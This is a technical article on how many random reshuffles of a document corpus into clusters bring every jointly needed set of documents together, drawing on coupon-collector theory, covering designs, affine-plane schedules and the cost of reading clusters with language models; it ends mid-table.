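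Redundancy helps most when it covers every part of the set. If the corpus contains two interchangeable versions of each of the three Norvale documents, there are eight sufficient sets, and 43 rounds are enough. In real investigations, important facts often leave more than one trace, so a calculation based on a single set can overestimate the number of rounds needed. But investigators can't know whether this is true of a fraud they haven't found.

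### When rounds are not independent or k is unknown

The formula also requires each reshuffle to be independent of the earlier ones. Computers generate random splits from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Suppose the investigator's program restarts every morning with the same seed and makes ten splits a day. After 299 rounds the readers have seen only ten different splits, and the chance that the Norvale documents have met is 9.6% instead of 95%. The average number of meetings is still about three, because the documents usually never meet but, if they do, they meet again every day.

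Moving only a few documents between rounds causes a milder version of the same problem, because documents that were apart tend to stay apart. Dependence between rounds can also help, if the splits are designed to make documents that have already met less likely to meet again.

Not knowing k is harder to fix. An investigator who runs 299 rounds because they expect a fraud of order 3 has a 26% chance of bringing together a given set of four and a 3% chance for a set of five. If the readers are careful, finding nothing is good evidence against a fraud of order 2 or 3, but little evidence against larger ones. The investigator should therefore report a separate confidence level for each k.

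RANSAC has a related problem, because the share of good points isn't known in advance. Programs estimate it from the best fit so far and adjust the number of draws as they go. The investigator can't do this, because a jointly needed set is undetectable until all of it is in one cluster.

In optimisation, *Cooperatively Coevolving Particle Swarms for Large Scale Optimization* (Li and Yao, 2011) describes an algorithm that draws a new group size at random from a fixed list during the run, so that the user doesn't have to choose one. Varying the cluster size makes sense for a corpus of documents if readers miss more in larger clusters. Suppose readers notice a connection with probability 0.9 in clusters of 100 documents but only 0.3 in clusters of 200. For a pair, the chance of discovery per round is higher with the smaller clusters, at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 against 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. For three documents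 it is higher with the larger clusters, at 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.012 against 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. An investigator who doesn't know k could run some rounds with each size.

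## How many reshuffles bring every set of k items together?

After the 307 rounds that will probably bring the three Norvale documents together, more than eight million other sets of three documents have still not shared a cluster. An investigator who wants to rule out every fraud of order 3, and not just have a good chance of catching one, needs full coverage, meaning that each of the 166,167,000 sets of three shares a cluster at least once.

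The coupon collector's problem is a simpler version that probability theorists have studied since de Moivre in 1711. Every cereal box contains one of N different coupons, all equally likely, and a collector wants the complete set. When j coupons are missing, the next box has a new one with probability j/N, so the average wait for a new coupon is N/j boxes. Adding these waits for j = N down to 1 gives an average total of N × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N) boxes. This total is 14.7 rolls for the six faces of a die, and close to N × (ln N + 0.577) for large N. The first half of the coupons takes about 0.69N boxes on average, while the last coupon alone takes N. *Asymptotic Results for Uniform Group Drawing in the Coupon Collector's Problem* (Berend and Sher, 2026) extends the classical result to coupons that come in groups.

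Here the coupons are the C(n,k) sets of k items, and each round is a box of m × C(s,k) different coupons. In the running case, a round contains 1,617,000 of the 166,167,000 sets of three. If no round repeated a set from an earlier one, 103 rounds would be enough. Random rounds often repeat sets, and repeats become more common as the collection fills up.

### A bound for all sets at once

A given set is still apart after R rounds with probability (1-p)^R, so the expected number of missing sets is C(n,k) × (1-p)^R. The chance that at least one set is missing can't be larger than this, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound. To get confidence 1 - δ, it is enough to make the expected number of missing sets no larger than δ. Taking logarithms as before gives

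R ≥ (ln C(n,k) + ln(1/δ)) / (-ln(1-p)).

The formula for one set is the same but omits the ln C(n,k) term. The two formulas compare as follows for ten clusters of 100 documents, with the exact p and 95% confidence.

| k | Sets of k in the corpus | Rounds for one given set | Rounds for all sets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 29 | 155 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 307 | 2,243 | 7.3 |
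| 4 | 41.4 billion | 3,163 | 28,973 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 8.25 trillion | 32,827 | 358,729 | 10.9 |

Covering all 166 million sets of three takes only about seven times as many rounds as covering one set, because each round brings together about 1% of the sets still missing. But at ten minutes per document, the reading for 2,243 rounds would still take about 374,000 hours.

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes comparatively few extra rounds, about 165 whether the target is one set or all of them. That is a 54% increase for one set but only 7% for full coverage.

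The union bound only needs to sum over the sets that matter. If the corpus contains 100 frauds of order 3, the chance that at least one of them never has its three pieces of evidence in the same cluster is at most 100 × (1-p)^R, and 778 rounds keep this below 5%. This calculation requires only a rough upper limit on the number of frauds, so full coverage is needed only when no such limit is known.

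### Sets that share documents

Sets that share documents are not brought together independently. If the invoice, the register extract and the travel record are in one cluster, then the invoice, the extract and a particular fourth document are together whenever the fourth is also in that cluster. The chance of this is 97/997, or about 0.097, ten times the usual 0.0097. The dependence is subtler for pairs. If A and B are together, the chance that A and C are together hardly changes, but if both pairs are together, B and C must be too.

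The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent, because expected numbers add up either way. Dependence can only make it overstate the number of rounds needed. Suppose a faulty shuffling program puts the whole corpus into a single cluster in one round out of 100, and otherwise spreads the documents so thinly that no three share a cluster. Each set of three then has p = 0.01, and the union bound gives 2,182 rounds. But all the sets come together in the same round, so 299 rounds are enough for 95% confidence. The example is adapted from one in *Speed and concentration of the covering time for structured coupon collectors* (Falgas-Ravry, Larsson and Markström, 2016), where each draw gives the collector either one coupon or, rarely, all of them. The paper uses its version to show that the true covering time can fall anywhere between the time for a single coupon and the union bound.

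So the bound is nearly tight only if the missing sets don't come in large clumps. We can check this with a lower bound. The chance that at least one set is missing is at least the expected number of missing sets minus the expected number of *pairs* of missing sets.

In the running case, suppose the expected number of missing sets of three is 0.05. If the sets were independent, the expected number of pairs of missing sets would be about 0.05²/2, or 0.00125. Two sets that share two documents are about seven times as likely to be missing together as two independent sets. But each set has only 2,991 such partners among 166 million, so they add less than 0.000001 to the expected number of pairs. Sets that share one document or none are missing together almost exactly as often as independent sets. The chance that at least one set is missing is therefore between 0.0487 and 0.05, and the union bound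 overstates the number of rounds needed by at most three out of 2,243. The same check gives the same result for sets of two and four.

### Random covering designs

Combinatorialists call a collection of equal-sized blocks a covering design if every set of k items lies inside at least one block. Good designs are hard to construct, and Godbole and Janson (1996), in *Random covering designs*, asked how many blocks it takes if one simply picks them at random. Written with s for the size of a block and k for the size of the sets, their answer is

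C(n,k)/C(s,k) × ln C(n,k).

This is a sharp threshold. As n grows, a collection even a small percentage smaller almost certainly misses some set, and one larger by the same percentage almost certainly misses none. They also find that near the threshold, when ln C(n,k) + c replaces ln C(n,k) in the formula, the chance of full coverage approaches exp(-e^(-c)), which is 5% for c = -1.1, 37% for c = 0 and 95% for c = 3.

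For sets of three in the running case, the formula gives 19,451 blocks, which the investigator's readers would read in 1,945 rounds. Applying the same limit to complete rounds, with their exact p, shows how the number of rounds needed to bring one set together differs from the number needed for all sets.

| Chance of success | Rounds for one given set of three | Rounds for all sets of three |
|---|---|---|
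| 5% | 6 | 1,824 |
| 50% | 71 | 1,974 |
| 95% | 307 | 2,240 |

The number of reshuffles needed to bring one particular set together depends mostly on chance. Covering every set takes as many reshuffles as the slowest of the 166 million sets, and with so many sets, that maximum is fairly predictable.

The limit comes from Godbole and Janson's proof that the number of sets that no block contains approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for a count of many rare and nearly independent events. Under this distribution, the chance of a zero count is e raised to minus the average. To see how one missing set affects the others, they delete every block that contains it. This can uncover other sets but never cover any, and it rarely uncovers many, so the missing sets are close enough to independent. The approximation is already good once the average number of missing sets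 is well below n/ln n. An earlier argument in the same paper, using a different inequality, worked only for blocks of at most 2k - 1 items, which for sets of three would mean clusters of at most five documents.

Athreya, Mukherjee and Mukherjee (2023), in *On a generalisation of the coupon collector problem*, reach the same threshold by treating each set as a "super-coupon". They prove that the average number of blocks needed to collect every set is C(n,k)/C(s,k) × ln C(n,k), with a relative error that becomes small as n grows. The leading term would be the same if each block supplied the same number of sets chosen freely from the whole corpus, rather than sets all drawn from the same s items. In 5,000 simulated collections of all pairs from 500 items, with blocks of ten, the completion times closely matched the predicted distribution.

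They also simulated blocks that change by only one item at a time, and conjecture that full coverage then takes s/k times as many blocks, or about 33 times as many for sets of three and clusters of 100. A reader would have one new document to read per block instead of 100, so the total new reading would fall to about a third. However, the reader would have to keep the other 99 documents in mind and compare the new one with all of them.

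### From random blocks to complete splits

The investigator's ten clusters in a round never overlap, whereas these independent random blocks can. Each cluster also holds a tenth of the corpus and so grows with it, whereas the theorems keep the block size fixed as the corpus grows. Godbole and Janson remark that the block size could also grow slowly.

Clusters in the same round don't overlap, so no set of k items can be in two of them, which slightly reduces the number of rounds needed. For all pairs at 95% confidence, the union bound gives 155 rounds with complete splits, compared with 1,619 independent clusters, the equivalent of 162 rounds.

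The union bound applies unchanged to complete splits, and so does the check that it is nearly tight in the running case. The Poisson distribution and the limit exp(-e^(-c)) carry over only by analogy, as do the 5% and 50% rows for all sets in the table above. They are unlikely to be far off, since the check showed hardly any clumping.

The position of the threshold has been proved in some cases. Falgas-Ravry and colleagues allow each coupon to be a random collection with any structure, so a whole round can be treated as a single coupon. Their theorems then imply that full coverage takes close to ln C(n,k)/p rounds if the number of clusters grows faster than ln n, and close to ln C(n,k)/(-ln(1-p)) rounds for pairs in a fixed number of clusters. The theorem's condition fails for three or more items in a fixed number of clusters, because too many sets overlap in two or more items.

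In *General Coverage Models*, Grunbaum and Yaakobi (2025) give an upper limit on the average covering time that applies to every kind of complete split. It requires only that all draws have the same size and that every coupon appears in equally many of the possible draws. The limit is slightly above the average for draws chosen freely from all coupons. For sets of three in the running case, that average is about 1,995 rounds. They conjecture that free draws are the slowest of all such schemes, which would mean that adding structure never increases the average covering time.

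### Why results about single items point the other way

Most recent work on collecting coupons in groups is about single coupons, or k = 1. If someone draws random clusters of 100 documents from a corpus of 1,000 until every document has appeared at least once, the bounds in *On a Conjecture of Schilling Regarding the Coupon Collector's Problem* (Berend and Sher, 2025) put the average between 71 and 73 draws. Dividing the corpus once into ten fixed clusters and drawing among those at random takes 29.3 draws on average. Berend and Sher prove that, for groups of two or more, choosing among all possible groups with equal probability is never the fastest method, except when the groups leave out just one coupon. In *Extremal distributions for (a:b)-cuts in hypergraphs and the coupon collector's problem*, Zderzhikov and Shabanov (2026) prove that whenever the group size divides the number of coupons,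 drawing from one fixed partition gives the highest chance of a complete collection after any number of draws.

Two documents in different parts of a fixed partition are never read together, however often the readers go through it, so a fixed partition is a very poor choice for jointly needed evidence. Overlap between successive groups is wasteful when each document only has to be read once, but new combinations can't arise without it.

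### Asking for more than one meeting

For every set of three to meet at least twice, 2,577 rounds are enough at 95% confidence, only 334 more than for one meeting. This figure comes from applying the union bound to sets that have met at most once.

By the time every set has met at least once, the average set has met about 19 times. Sets that have met only once are therefore also rare, and a few more rounds bring them together again. Godbole, Grubb and colleagues (2018) prove in *Threshold Progressions in a Variety of Covering and Packing Contexts* that, for random blocks, covering every set λ times instead of once replaces ln C(n,k) in the threshold with ln C(n,k) + (λ-1) × ln ln C(n,k). For sets of three in the running case, ln C(n,k) is 18.9, and each extra covering adds only 2.9.

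This makes full coverage more useful than it first appears when readers miss things. Running 2,243 rounds gives them about 22 chances to notice a typical fraud, provided that their misses are independent.

### Covering most sets is much cheaper

Each set has a chance of 1 - (1-p)^R of sharing a cluster at least once in R rounds, so on average that fraction of all sets is brought together. For sets of three in the running example, the expected number of sets that have never shared a cluster falls to a tenth about every 236 rounds.

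| Rounds | Share of sets of three that have met | Expected number still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 307 | 95% | 8.3 million |
| 471 | 99% | 1.7 million |
| 942 | 99.99% | 16,600 |
| 1,413 | 99.9999% | 166 |
| 1,936 | all but about one | 1 |
| 2,243 | all, with 95% confidence | 0.05 |

Covering 99% of the sets takes 471 rounds, and covering the last 1% takes another 1,772. Athreya and colleagues prove the corresponding result for random blocks. To cover all but a share α of the sets, ln(1/α) replaces ln C(n,k) in the average, so the logarithm no longer depends on the size of the corpus. With ten clusters, even for a million documents, covering 99% of sets of three takes about 460 rounds and full coverage about 4,240, assuming readers could handle clusters of 100,000 documents.

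The investigator can also avoid most of the long tail by stopping the random rounds early and reading each missing set separately. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) uses this method in an appendix to prove a bound on covering designs, drawing random blocks and then adding one for each set still uncovered. A computer can record which sets have met without anyone reading a document. After 868 rounds, about 34,000 sets of three are missing. Reading them separately takes some 103,000 document readings, the same as 103 rounds. The total is equivalent to 971 rounds, less than half the 2,243 needed for a 95% chance of coverage with random rounds alone, and coverage is certain. Schedules planned from the start can do even better.

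### When an average is all that is needed

A few reshuffles can be enough when the goal is an average over all pairs of data points, because no particular pair has to meet. One such average is the AUC, a common score for systems that separate two classes, such as faulty and normal machines. It is the share of pairs, one from each class, that the system ranks in the right order. When the data are spread over many computers, most pairs are never on the same computer. Vogel, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs in Large-Scale Distributed Tuplewise Estimation and Learning*, point out that bringing every pair together would require a massive amount of communication. They propose redistributing the data at random a few times and averaging the results.

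Their analysis separates the variance of the estimate (its expected squared error) into a part that comes from individual data points and a part that comes from pairs. Splitting the data doesn't affect the first part. With m machines and R random splits, it multiplies the pair part by

1 + (m-1)/R,

compared with an average over all pairs. With ten machines the factor is 10 for a single split and 3.25 for four. Whether this matters depends on how large the pair part was to begin with. If most of the error comes from having few data points in one class, reshuffling achieves little.

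Vogel and colleagues simulated 5,000 points in one class and 50 in the other, using ten machines and four splits, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Four splits bring only 34% of the 250,000 pairs together. By the union bound, it would take 147 splits to bring every pair together at least once with 95% confidence. They confirmed that redistributing the points reduces the error, and that it matters more the closer the true AUC is to 1. When the AUC is that high, the system gets only a few unusual pairs wrong, so the estimate depends on how many of those pairs land on the same machine.

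They then trained a system to detect anomalies in a standard dataset of about 49,000 points, of which 7% are anomalies. The training data contained more than 100 million pairs, but each of 100 machines held only about 10,200, so about 1% of the pairs were available at any time. Without redistribution, the median result over 100 runs was clearly worse and the runs differed widely. Redistributing the data every 25 training steps was enough to remove most of the problem.

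A few splits work here because the pairs that meet are a random sample of all pairs, and each pair has only a small effect on the average. Finding a fraud that only three particular documents reveal depends on that one set meeting. Four rounds bring the Norvale documents together with probability 3.8%, and if they don't meet, the other sets of three that did meet can't reveal the fraud. Even after 471 rounds, when readers have seen 99% of all sets of three, a corpus with 100 separate frauds of this kind will on average still contain one whose three documents no reader has seen together.

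## How much better can a planned schedule of splits do?

It takes 2,243 random rounds to bring every set of three together, and by then the average set has been together about 22 times, so most of the reading is repetition. An investigator can avoid most of these repeats by planning the splits in advance, without knowing what the documents contain.

### The fewest rounds any schedule needs

With no repeats at all, 103 rounds would bring every set of three together, and no schedule can do it in fewer. In general, a round covers m × C(s,k) of the C(n,k) sets, so every schedule needs at least

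C(n,k) / (m × C(s,k)) = 1/p

rounds. This is also the average wait for one given set under random reshuffling. A perfect plan would therefore bring all 166 million sets together in the time that random splits take, on average, to bring together one.

Letting clusters overlap freely instead of using complete splits doesn't lower the total amount of reading. This follows from a recipe in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Cost of a Map-Reduce Computation* (Afrati, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2012). The paper studies the lowest possible replication rate for computations spread over many machines, each of which can take only a limited number of inputs.

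Suppose the clusters have sizes s_1, s_2 and so on, none larger than s. Cluster i contains C(s_i,k) sets, and these numbers must add up to at least C(n,k). Larger clusters contain more sets per document, so C(s_i,k) is at most s_i × C(s,k)/s. The total number of readings, which is the sum of the s_i, is therefore at least s × C(n,k)/C(s,k). Dividing by n gives

replication rate ≥ s × C(n,k) / (n × C(s,k)),

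which is 1/p again, because n/s = m.

The bound is high because the items in every set have to share a cluster. Afrati, Das Sarma and colleagues also apply their recipe to strings of zeros and ones where only strings that differ in exactly one place have to share a cluster. There are 1,048,576 strings of length 20. With clusters of 1,024, two readings per string are enough. One round groups the strings by their first ten digits and the other by their last ten. Two strings that differ in one place agree on one of the halves, so they share a cluster in one of the rounds. If every pair had to share a cluster, each string would need at least 1,025 readings. Knowing which items could belong together can therefore reduce the number of readings far more than a good schedule can.

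Rounding up to whole clusters raises the minimum number of rounds slightly. Any two documents must share a cluster with each of the other 998, and each cluster that contains both covers 98 of them. Since 998/98 is about 10.2, the two documents must share at least 11 clusters. Each document has 999 partners, so it needs at least 999 × 11 = 10,989 meetings with them. A round provides 99 meetings, so the schedule needs at least 111 rounds. This argument is due to Schönheim, and Gordon, Kuperberg and colleagues call it the best general lower bound for covering designs in *Asymptotically optimal covering designs*.

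### A simple schedule from bundles

To cover all pairs, the investigator can divide the 1,000 documents into 20 bundles of 50 and make each cluster from two bundles. The bundles form 190 pairs, which can be scheduled in 19 rounds of ten, like the games in a league where each of 20 teams plays every other team once. Documents in different bundles share a cluster in the round that pairs their bundles, and documents in the same bundle share one in every round. This schedule is certain to cover all pairs in 19 rounds, whereas random splits take 155 rounds to do so with 95% confidence.

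Bundles also help when documents differ in length. Afrati, Dolev and colleagues prove in *Assignment Problems of Different-Sized Inputs in MapReduce* (2015) that finding the best schedule for pairs is then NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist for large cases. If no document takes up more than half of a reader's capacity, their method packs the documents into bundles of at most half that capacity and pairs the bundles. The total reading is at most four times the theoretical minimum.

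For sets of three, the investigator can divide the documents into 30 bundles of 33 or 34 and put three bundles in each cluster. Any three documents lie in at most three bundles, so if the schedule uses every possible choice of three bundles, some cluster will contain all three documents. There are 4,060 such choices. Baranyai's theorem, which Keevash (2018) generalises in *The existence of designs II*, guarantees that the investigator can arrange them into 406 rounds of ten clusters, with every bundle used once per round.

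With m clusters and sets of k, this method takes C(km-1, k-1) rounds. This number doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so its formula doesn't have the logarithm that appears in the one for random splits. But for large m, it is about m^(k-1) multiplied by k^(k-1)/(k-1)!. This multiplier is 2 for pairs, 4.5 for sets of three and about 26 for sets of five.

### Lines on a grid

Geometry gives a better schedule for some numbers of clusters. For example, nine documents, numbered row by row in a 3 × 3 grid, can be split into three clusters in each of four rounds so that every pair shares a cluster exactly once.

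| Round | Cluster 0 | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rows) | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 1 (diagonals) | 1, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 9 | 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 (diagonals) | 1, 5, 9 | 3, 4, 8 | 2, 6, 7 |
| 3 (columns) | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 |

The diagonals continue on the opposite side when they reach the edge of the grid. Afrati, Dolev and colleagues describe the rule for a grid of q rows and q columns, both numbered from 0. In round t, the document in row i and column j goes to the cluster whose number is the remainder when i + t × j is divided by q. After rounds 0 to q - 1, one last round uses the columns as clusters.

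Two documents in different columns, j and j', share a cluster in round t if i + t × j and i' + t × j' leave the same remainder when divided by q, which means that t × (j - j') and i' - i do too. When q is prime, exactly one t between 0 and q - 1 satisfies this. Documents in the same column share a cluster only in the last round.

With q = 31, the grid holds 961 documents, and 32 rounds of 31 clusters put each of the 461,280 pairs in the same cluster exactly once. This equals the lower bound of 1/p rounds, since p is 30/960, or 1/32. Random splits would need about 506 rounds for a 95% chance of bringing every pair together at least once.

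Mathematicians call such a grid an affine plane of order q. Its clusters are lines, and each round is a set of parallel lines. *Class-uniformly resolvable designs with all but one block having size two* (2026) gives the lines as y = rx + i and x = i, the usual equations for a straight line, but with remainders in place of ordinary numbers. The lines with a given slope r form one round. As in ordinary geometry, exactly one line passes through any two points.

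The rule fails when q is 10. If two documents are two columns and one row apart, t would have to satisfy 2t = 1 or 2t = 9 in remainders after division by 10, which is impossible because 2t is always even. The method works for powers of primes, such as 4, 8 and 9, if a different arithmetic is used, but it cannot work for 10. A search that took thousands of hours on supercomputers showed that no plane of order 10 exists, as Hall, Kelly and Tian (2023) recount in *Optimal Data Distribution for Big-Data All-to-All Comparison*. *Constructions of General Covering Designs* (Montecalvo, 2012) quotes a theorem that m clusters can cover all pairs in m + 1 rounds only if there is an affine plane of order m and m divides the cluster size. Ten clusters therefore need at least 12 rounds.

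The investigator can get round this by using 11 clusters. Hall and colleagues place a group of items at each point, so the design depends only on the number of machines. Spreading 1,000 documents over the 121 points of an 11 × 11 grid puts eight or nine at each point. Every cluster then has at most 99 documents, and over 12 rounds every pair of documents shares a cluster at least once.

### Planes for larger sets

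For sets of three, the grid needs a third dimension. Each of 1,331 documents gets its own whole-number coordinates x, y and z, from 0 to 10. Each round uses three numbers a, b and c from the same range, not all zero, and assigns each document to the cluster whose number is the remainder when ax + by + cz is divided by 11. The clusters are 11 parallel planes of 121 documents each. There are 1,330 choices of a, b and c, but multiplying all three by the same nonzero number modulo 11 only renumbers the clusters. Each split therefore appears ten times, which leaves 133 different rounds.

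Three documents share a cluster if the second and third each get the same number as the first. These conditions are two linear equations in a, b and c, both with zero on one side. Two such equations in three unknowns always have a solution in which a, b and c are not all zero, so at least one of the 133 rounds puts the three documents in the same cluster.

The same argument works for any k, with k - 1 equations in k unknowns. If q is a prime power, q^k documents in q clusters need

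(q^k - 1)/(q - 1) = 1 + q + ... + q^(k-1)

rounds. In higher dimensions the clusters are called hyperplanes, and Gordon and colleagues state that no collection of fewer blocks of that size covers all the sets.

For the 1,331 documents, the simple count gives a minimum of 124 rounds, while the planned schedule takes 133. The schedule takes more because the 0.7% of sets whose three documents lie on one line share a cluster 12 times, while all other sets do so exactly once. Random splits of the same documents would need about 2,800 rounds for 95% confidence, 21 times as many as the schedule.

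The next table applies these methods to the running example of 1,000 documents. The minimum for pairs comes from the theorem in Montecalvo, and the other minimums come from Schönheim's argument.

| k | Minimum for any plan, 10 clusters of 100 | Lines and planes, 11 clusters averaging 91 | Bundles, 10 clusters of about 100 | Random splits, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 19 | 155 |
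| 3 | 111 | 133 | 406 | 2,243 |
| 4 | 1,141 | 1,464 | 9,139 | 28,973 |
| 5 | 11,716 | 16,105 | 211,876 | 358,729 |

For k of 3 or more, the geometric schedule has more points than the corpus has documents, so cluster sizes vary if the investigator puts the documents at random points. For sets of three, one or two clusters in 100 will have slightly more than 100 documents. For sets of four, some clusters will have over 120. Readers with a firm limit would need more clusters. With 16, hardly any would exceed 100 documents, and sets of four would take 4,369 rounds, still less than a sixth of the figure for random splits.

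### What is known for other sizes

A schedule achieves the simple counting bound exactly when every set of k pieces shares a cluster once and only once. The oldest famous example is a puzzle that Kirkman published in 1850. Fifteen schoolgirls walk in rows of three on seven days, and no two may share a row twice. Each girl has 14 companions and walks with two a day, so seven days are just enough for every pair to share a row.

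Keevash proves that such schedules of complete splits exist for any k and any fixed cluster size, provided that the corpus is large enough and certain divisibility conditions hold. Ray-Chaudhuri and Wilson proved the case of pairs in 1973. For sets of three, one condition is that s - 2 divides n - 2. The running case fails this condition because 98 doesn't divide 998. The theorem also keeps the cluster size fixed as the corpus grows, so it has little bearing on the running case.

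The social golfer problem is to schedule as many rounds as possible without any pair meeting twice. Miller, Valkov and Abel (2025), in *Combinatorial solutions to the Social Golfer Problem*, trace it to a question posted online in 1998 about 32 golfers who play weekly in groups of four. Each golfer has 31 possible partners and plays with three a week, so ten weeks is the limit, and a known design achieves it. Every golfer has then missed exactly one other. Covering every pair takes an eleventh week, in which each group combines two of the missed pairs and some golfers meet again. The paper provides schedules for up to 150 participants, though for some sizes these are only the best known.

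Avoiding repeats one round at a time is much less effective than planning the whole schedule. *A Greedy Algorithm for the Social Golfer and the Oberwolfach Problem* (Schmand, Schröder and Vargas Koch, 2020) proves that for n players in groups of k, this approach guarantees only n/(k(k-1)) rounds, rounded down. For 24 players in groups of three, that is four rounds, although counting partners gives an upper limit of 11. The approach can get stuck after four rounds if nine of the players have played only one another, as in the 3 × 3 grid. Those nine must then all be in different groups, but there are only eight.

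Much of the literature on covering designs concerns single blocks, which need not combine into complete splits. That doesn't matter if the investigator hands out clusters one at a time, because the amount of reading depends only on the number of clusters. Rödl proved in 1985 that, for fixed block size s and fixed k, the ratio of the smallest covering's size to C(n,k)/C(s,k) approaches 1 as the corpus size n grows. The existence conjecture makes a stronger claim: when n is large enough and meets the necessary divisibility conditions, some set of blocks covers every set of k pieces exactly once. This conjecture has now been proved, and *Refined Absorption* (2025) gives a new proof.

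Gordon and colleagues show that a simple procedure reaches Rödl's limit. It goes through all possible blocks in random order, keeps each one that contains no set already covered, then adds one block for each set still uncovered. They conjecture that the excess over the minimum shrinks like n^(-(s-k)/(C(s,k)-1)), and their simulation results for blocks of three to five items are roughly consistent with this. But for blocks of 100 and sets of three, the exponent would be about -0.0006. Halving the excess would then require a corpus about 10^500 times larger, so the limit is not useful for clusters of this size.

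Exact minimums are rarely known, even for pairs. Bailey, Burgess and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized covering designs and clique coverings*, report that all of them are known when the corpus is at most 3.25 times the size of a block, but with ten clusters the corpus is ten times the size of a block.

### How much a plan helps one set

The investigator may care only about finding the Norvale fraud, not about covering every set. A better rule for making a single split can't help with that unless it uses the documents' content. Every split into ten clusters of 100 brings together the same number of sets of three, so the average chance over all such sets is always p, or 0.00973. A rule that gives some sets a higher chance must give others a lower one. A uniform random split gives every set exactly p, and no content-blind rule with the same cluster sizes can give every set more.

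A plan helps only across rounds, by avoiding repeated sets of k documents. In R rounds, at most R × m × C(s,k) different sets can share a cluster, so if the Norvale documents are equally likely to be any three, the chance that they share a cluster at least once is at most R × p. Random splits give 1 - (1-p)^R. After 20 rounds, a plan would give at most 19.5% and random splits give 17.8%. The ratio between the two is largest after about 1/p rounds, when a plan with no repeats would reach 100% and random splits reach 63%. For a 95% chance, a plan needs at least 98 rounds, compared with 307 for random splits.

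To get equal chances from a plan, the investigator should assign documents to grid positions at random. A fixed order could leave related documents apart until the last round, which is a problem if the money runs out halfway.

Readers who miss connections reduce the benefit further, because most sets meet only once in a geometric schedule. With 1,331 documents and readers who notice half the time, one pass of 133 rounds gives most frauds of order 3 a 50% chance of discovery. Five passes, or 665 rounds, raise this to 97% if misses are independent. The plan is then only slightly better than random splits, which take about 740 rounds to give one such fraud a 95% chance of discovery.

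For full coverage, random splits take roughly m^(k-1) × (ln C(n,k) + ln(1/δ)) rounds, and good plans remove most or all of the factor in brackets. In the running case, that factor is about 16 for pairs and 22 for sets of three, and the latter would rise to only about 43 with a million documents. The factor m^(k-1) remains because it comes from the counting bound. With ten clusters, adding two documents to the set multiplies m^(k-1) by 100, so even the best plan for sets of five takes more than five times as many rounds as random splits take for sets of three.

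## How does the cost grow as more items are needed together?

With ten clusters, each additional item in a jointly needed set multiplies the number of rounds by about ten. The total work also depends on how much work it takes to read one cluster. Suppose reading a cluster of s documents takes s^a units of work. If a reader goes through every document once, a is 1, since twice as many documents take twice as long. If the reader compares every document with every other, a is about 2.

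A round costs m × s^a, which is m × (n/m)^a. Multiplying this by the m^(k-1) × ln(1/δ) rounds that one given set needs gives

total cost ≈ n^a × m^(k-a) × ln(1/δ).

For full coverage, ln C(n,k) + ln(1/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), and the rest stays the same.

When a is smaller than k, the exponent of m is positive, so fewer, larger clusters always take less total work. With simple reading (a = 1), for example, the total is n × m^(k-1) × ln(1/δ). When a equals k, m drops out of the formula. This happens if the investigator is looking for a pair and readers compare all pairs in their clusters. Larger clusters then take fewer rounds, but the extra work in each round cancels the saving. When a is larger than k, smaller clusters take less total work, though they can't be smaller than k. For example, if readers checked every set of three while looking for a pair, doubling the number of clusters would halve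 the total work.

If each cluster has its own reader and the rounds follow one another, the search takes as long as one reader needs to read R × s documents, or about n × m^(k-2) × ln(1/δ). For a pair, the number of readers makes almost no difference. For three documents, adding readers by making the clusters smaller slows the search. Ten readers with clusters of 100 documents must each read 30,700 documents for 95% confidence, while twenty readers with clusters of 50 must each read 63,450. Giving the extra ten readers clusters of 100 from a different split would instead halve the time that ten readers need.

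Afrati, Das Sarma and colleagues discuss this choice for computer clusters, where sending data to a machine and using its time both cost money. They recommend writing the total cost as a function of cluster size and finding its minimum. If waiting time also matters, they add a term for the time a single machine takes, which limits how large clusters should be.

### Larger clusters and less reliable readers

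Halving the number of clusters doubles their size and divides the number of rounds by about 2^(k-1). With simple reading, the cost falls by the same factor if readers notice connections as reliably in the larger clusters.

If readers are less likely to notice a connection in a larger cluster, the investigator can weigh that loss against the higher chance that all k documents land together. Doubling the cluster size is worthwhile as long as readers' chance of noticing the connection falls by less than a factor of 2^(k-1), which is 2 for a pair and 16 for five documents.

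If the chance that a reader notices a connection falls in proportion to s^(-b), the exponent in the cost formula becomes k - a - b, so unreliability has the same effect as an additional reading cost. In the earlier example, readers notice 90% of connections in clusters of 100 and 30% in clusters of 200, which makes b about 1.6. With a = 1, a + b is about 2.6. Small clusters were better for pairs because 2 is below this sum, and large clusters were better for sets of three because 3 is above it.

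Reliability might instead fall by a constant percentage with each extra document, so that r = e^(-s/c) for some constant c. The number of rounds is then proportional to e^(s/c) / s^(k-1), which is smallest when

s = (k-1) × c.

At that size, readers notice 37% of the pairs that matter, 14% of the sets of three and 2% of the sets of five. If c is 100, the best cluster size for sets of five is 400 documents. Clusters of that size need about a thirteenth as many rounds as clusters of 100, even though readers miss nearly all of the sets. This advantage is hard to rely on in practice, because the assumption that misses are independent becomes less plausible as readers miss more.

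How steeply reliability falls depends on the task. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports scores on a passage retrieval test of 100% for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for inputs up to twice as long, a loss far too small to justify smaller clusters. Combining evidence is harder. Every model tested in *MMReD* did worse as the number of observations grew, and the best model passed only 43.9% of the time on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which tests models on long and fragmented medical records.

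### The running case in tokens

Suppose each of the investigator's documents has 1,000 tokens. The corpus then has a million tokens, slightly more than the 922,000 that GPT-6 Astra accepts as input. A cluster of 100 documents has 100,000 tokens, and a round covers the whole corpus. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model of that name at $8 per million input tokens, so a round costs $8. The table shows what it takes to bring one given set together with 95% confidence.

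| k | Rounds, 10 clusters | Tokens | Cost | Rounds, 2 clusters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
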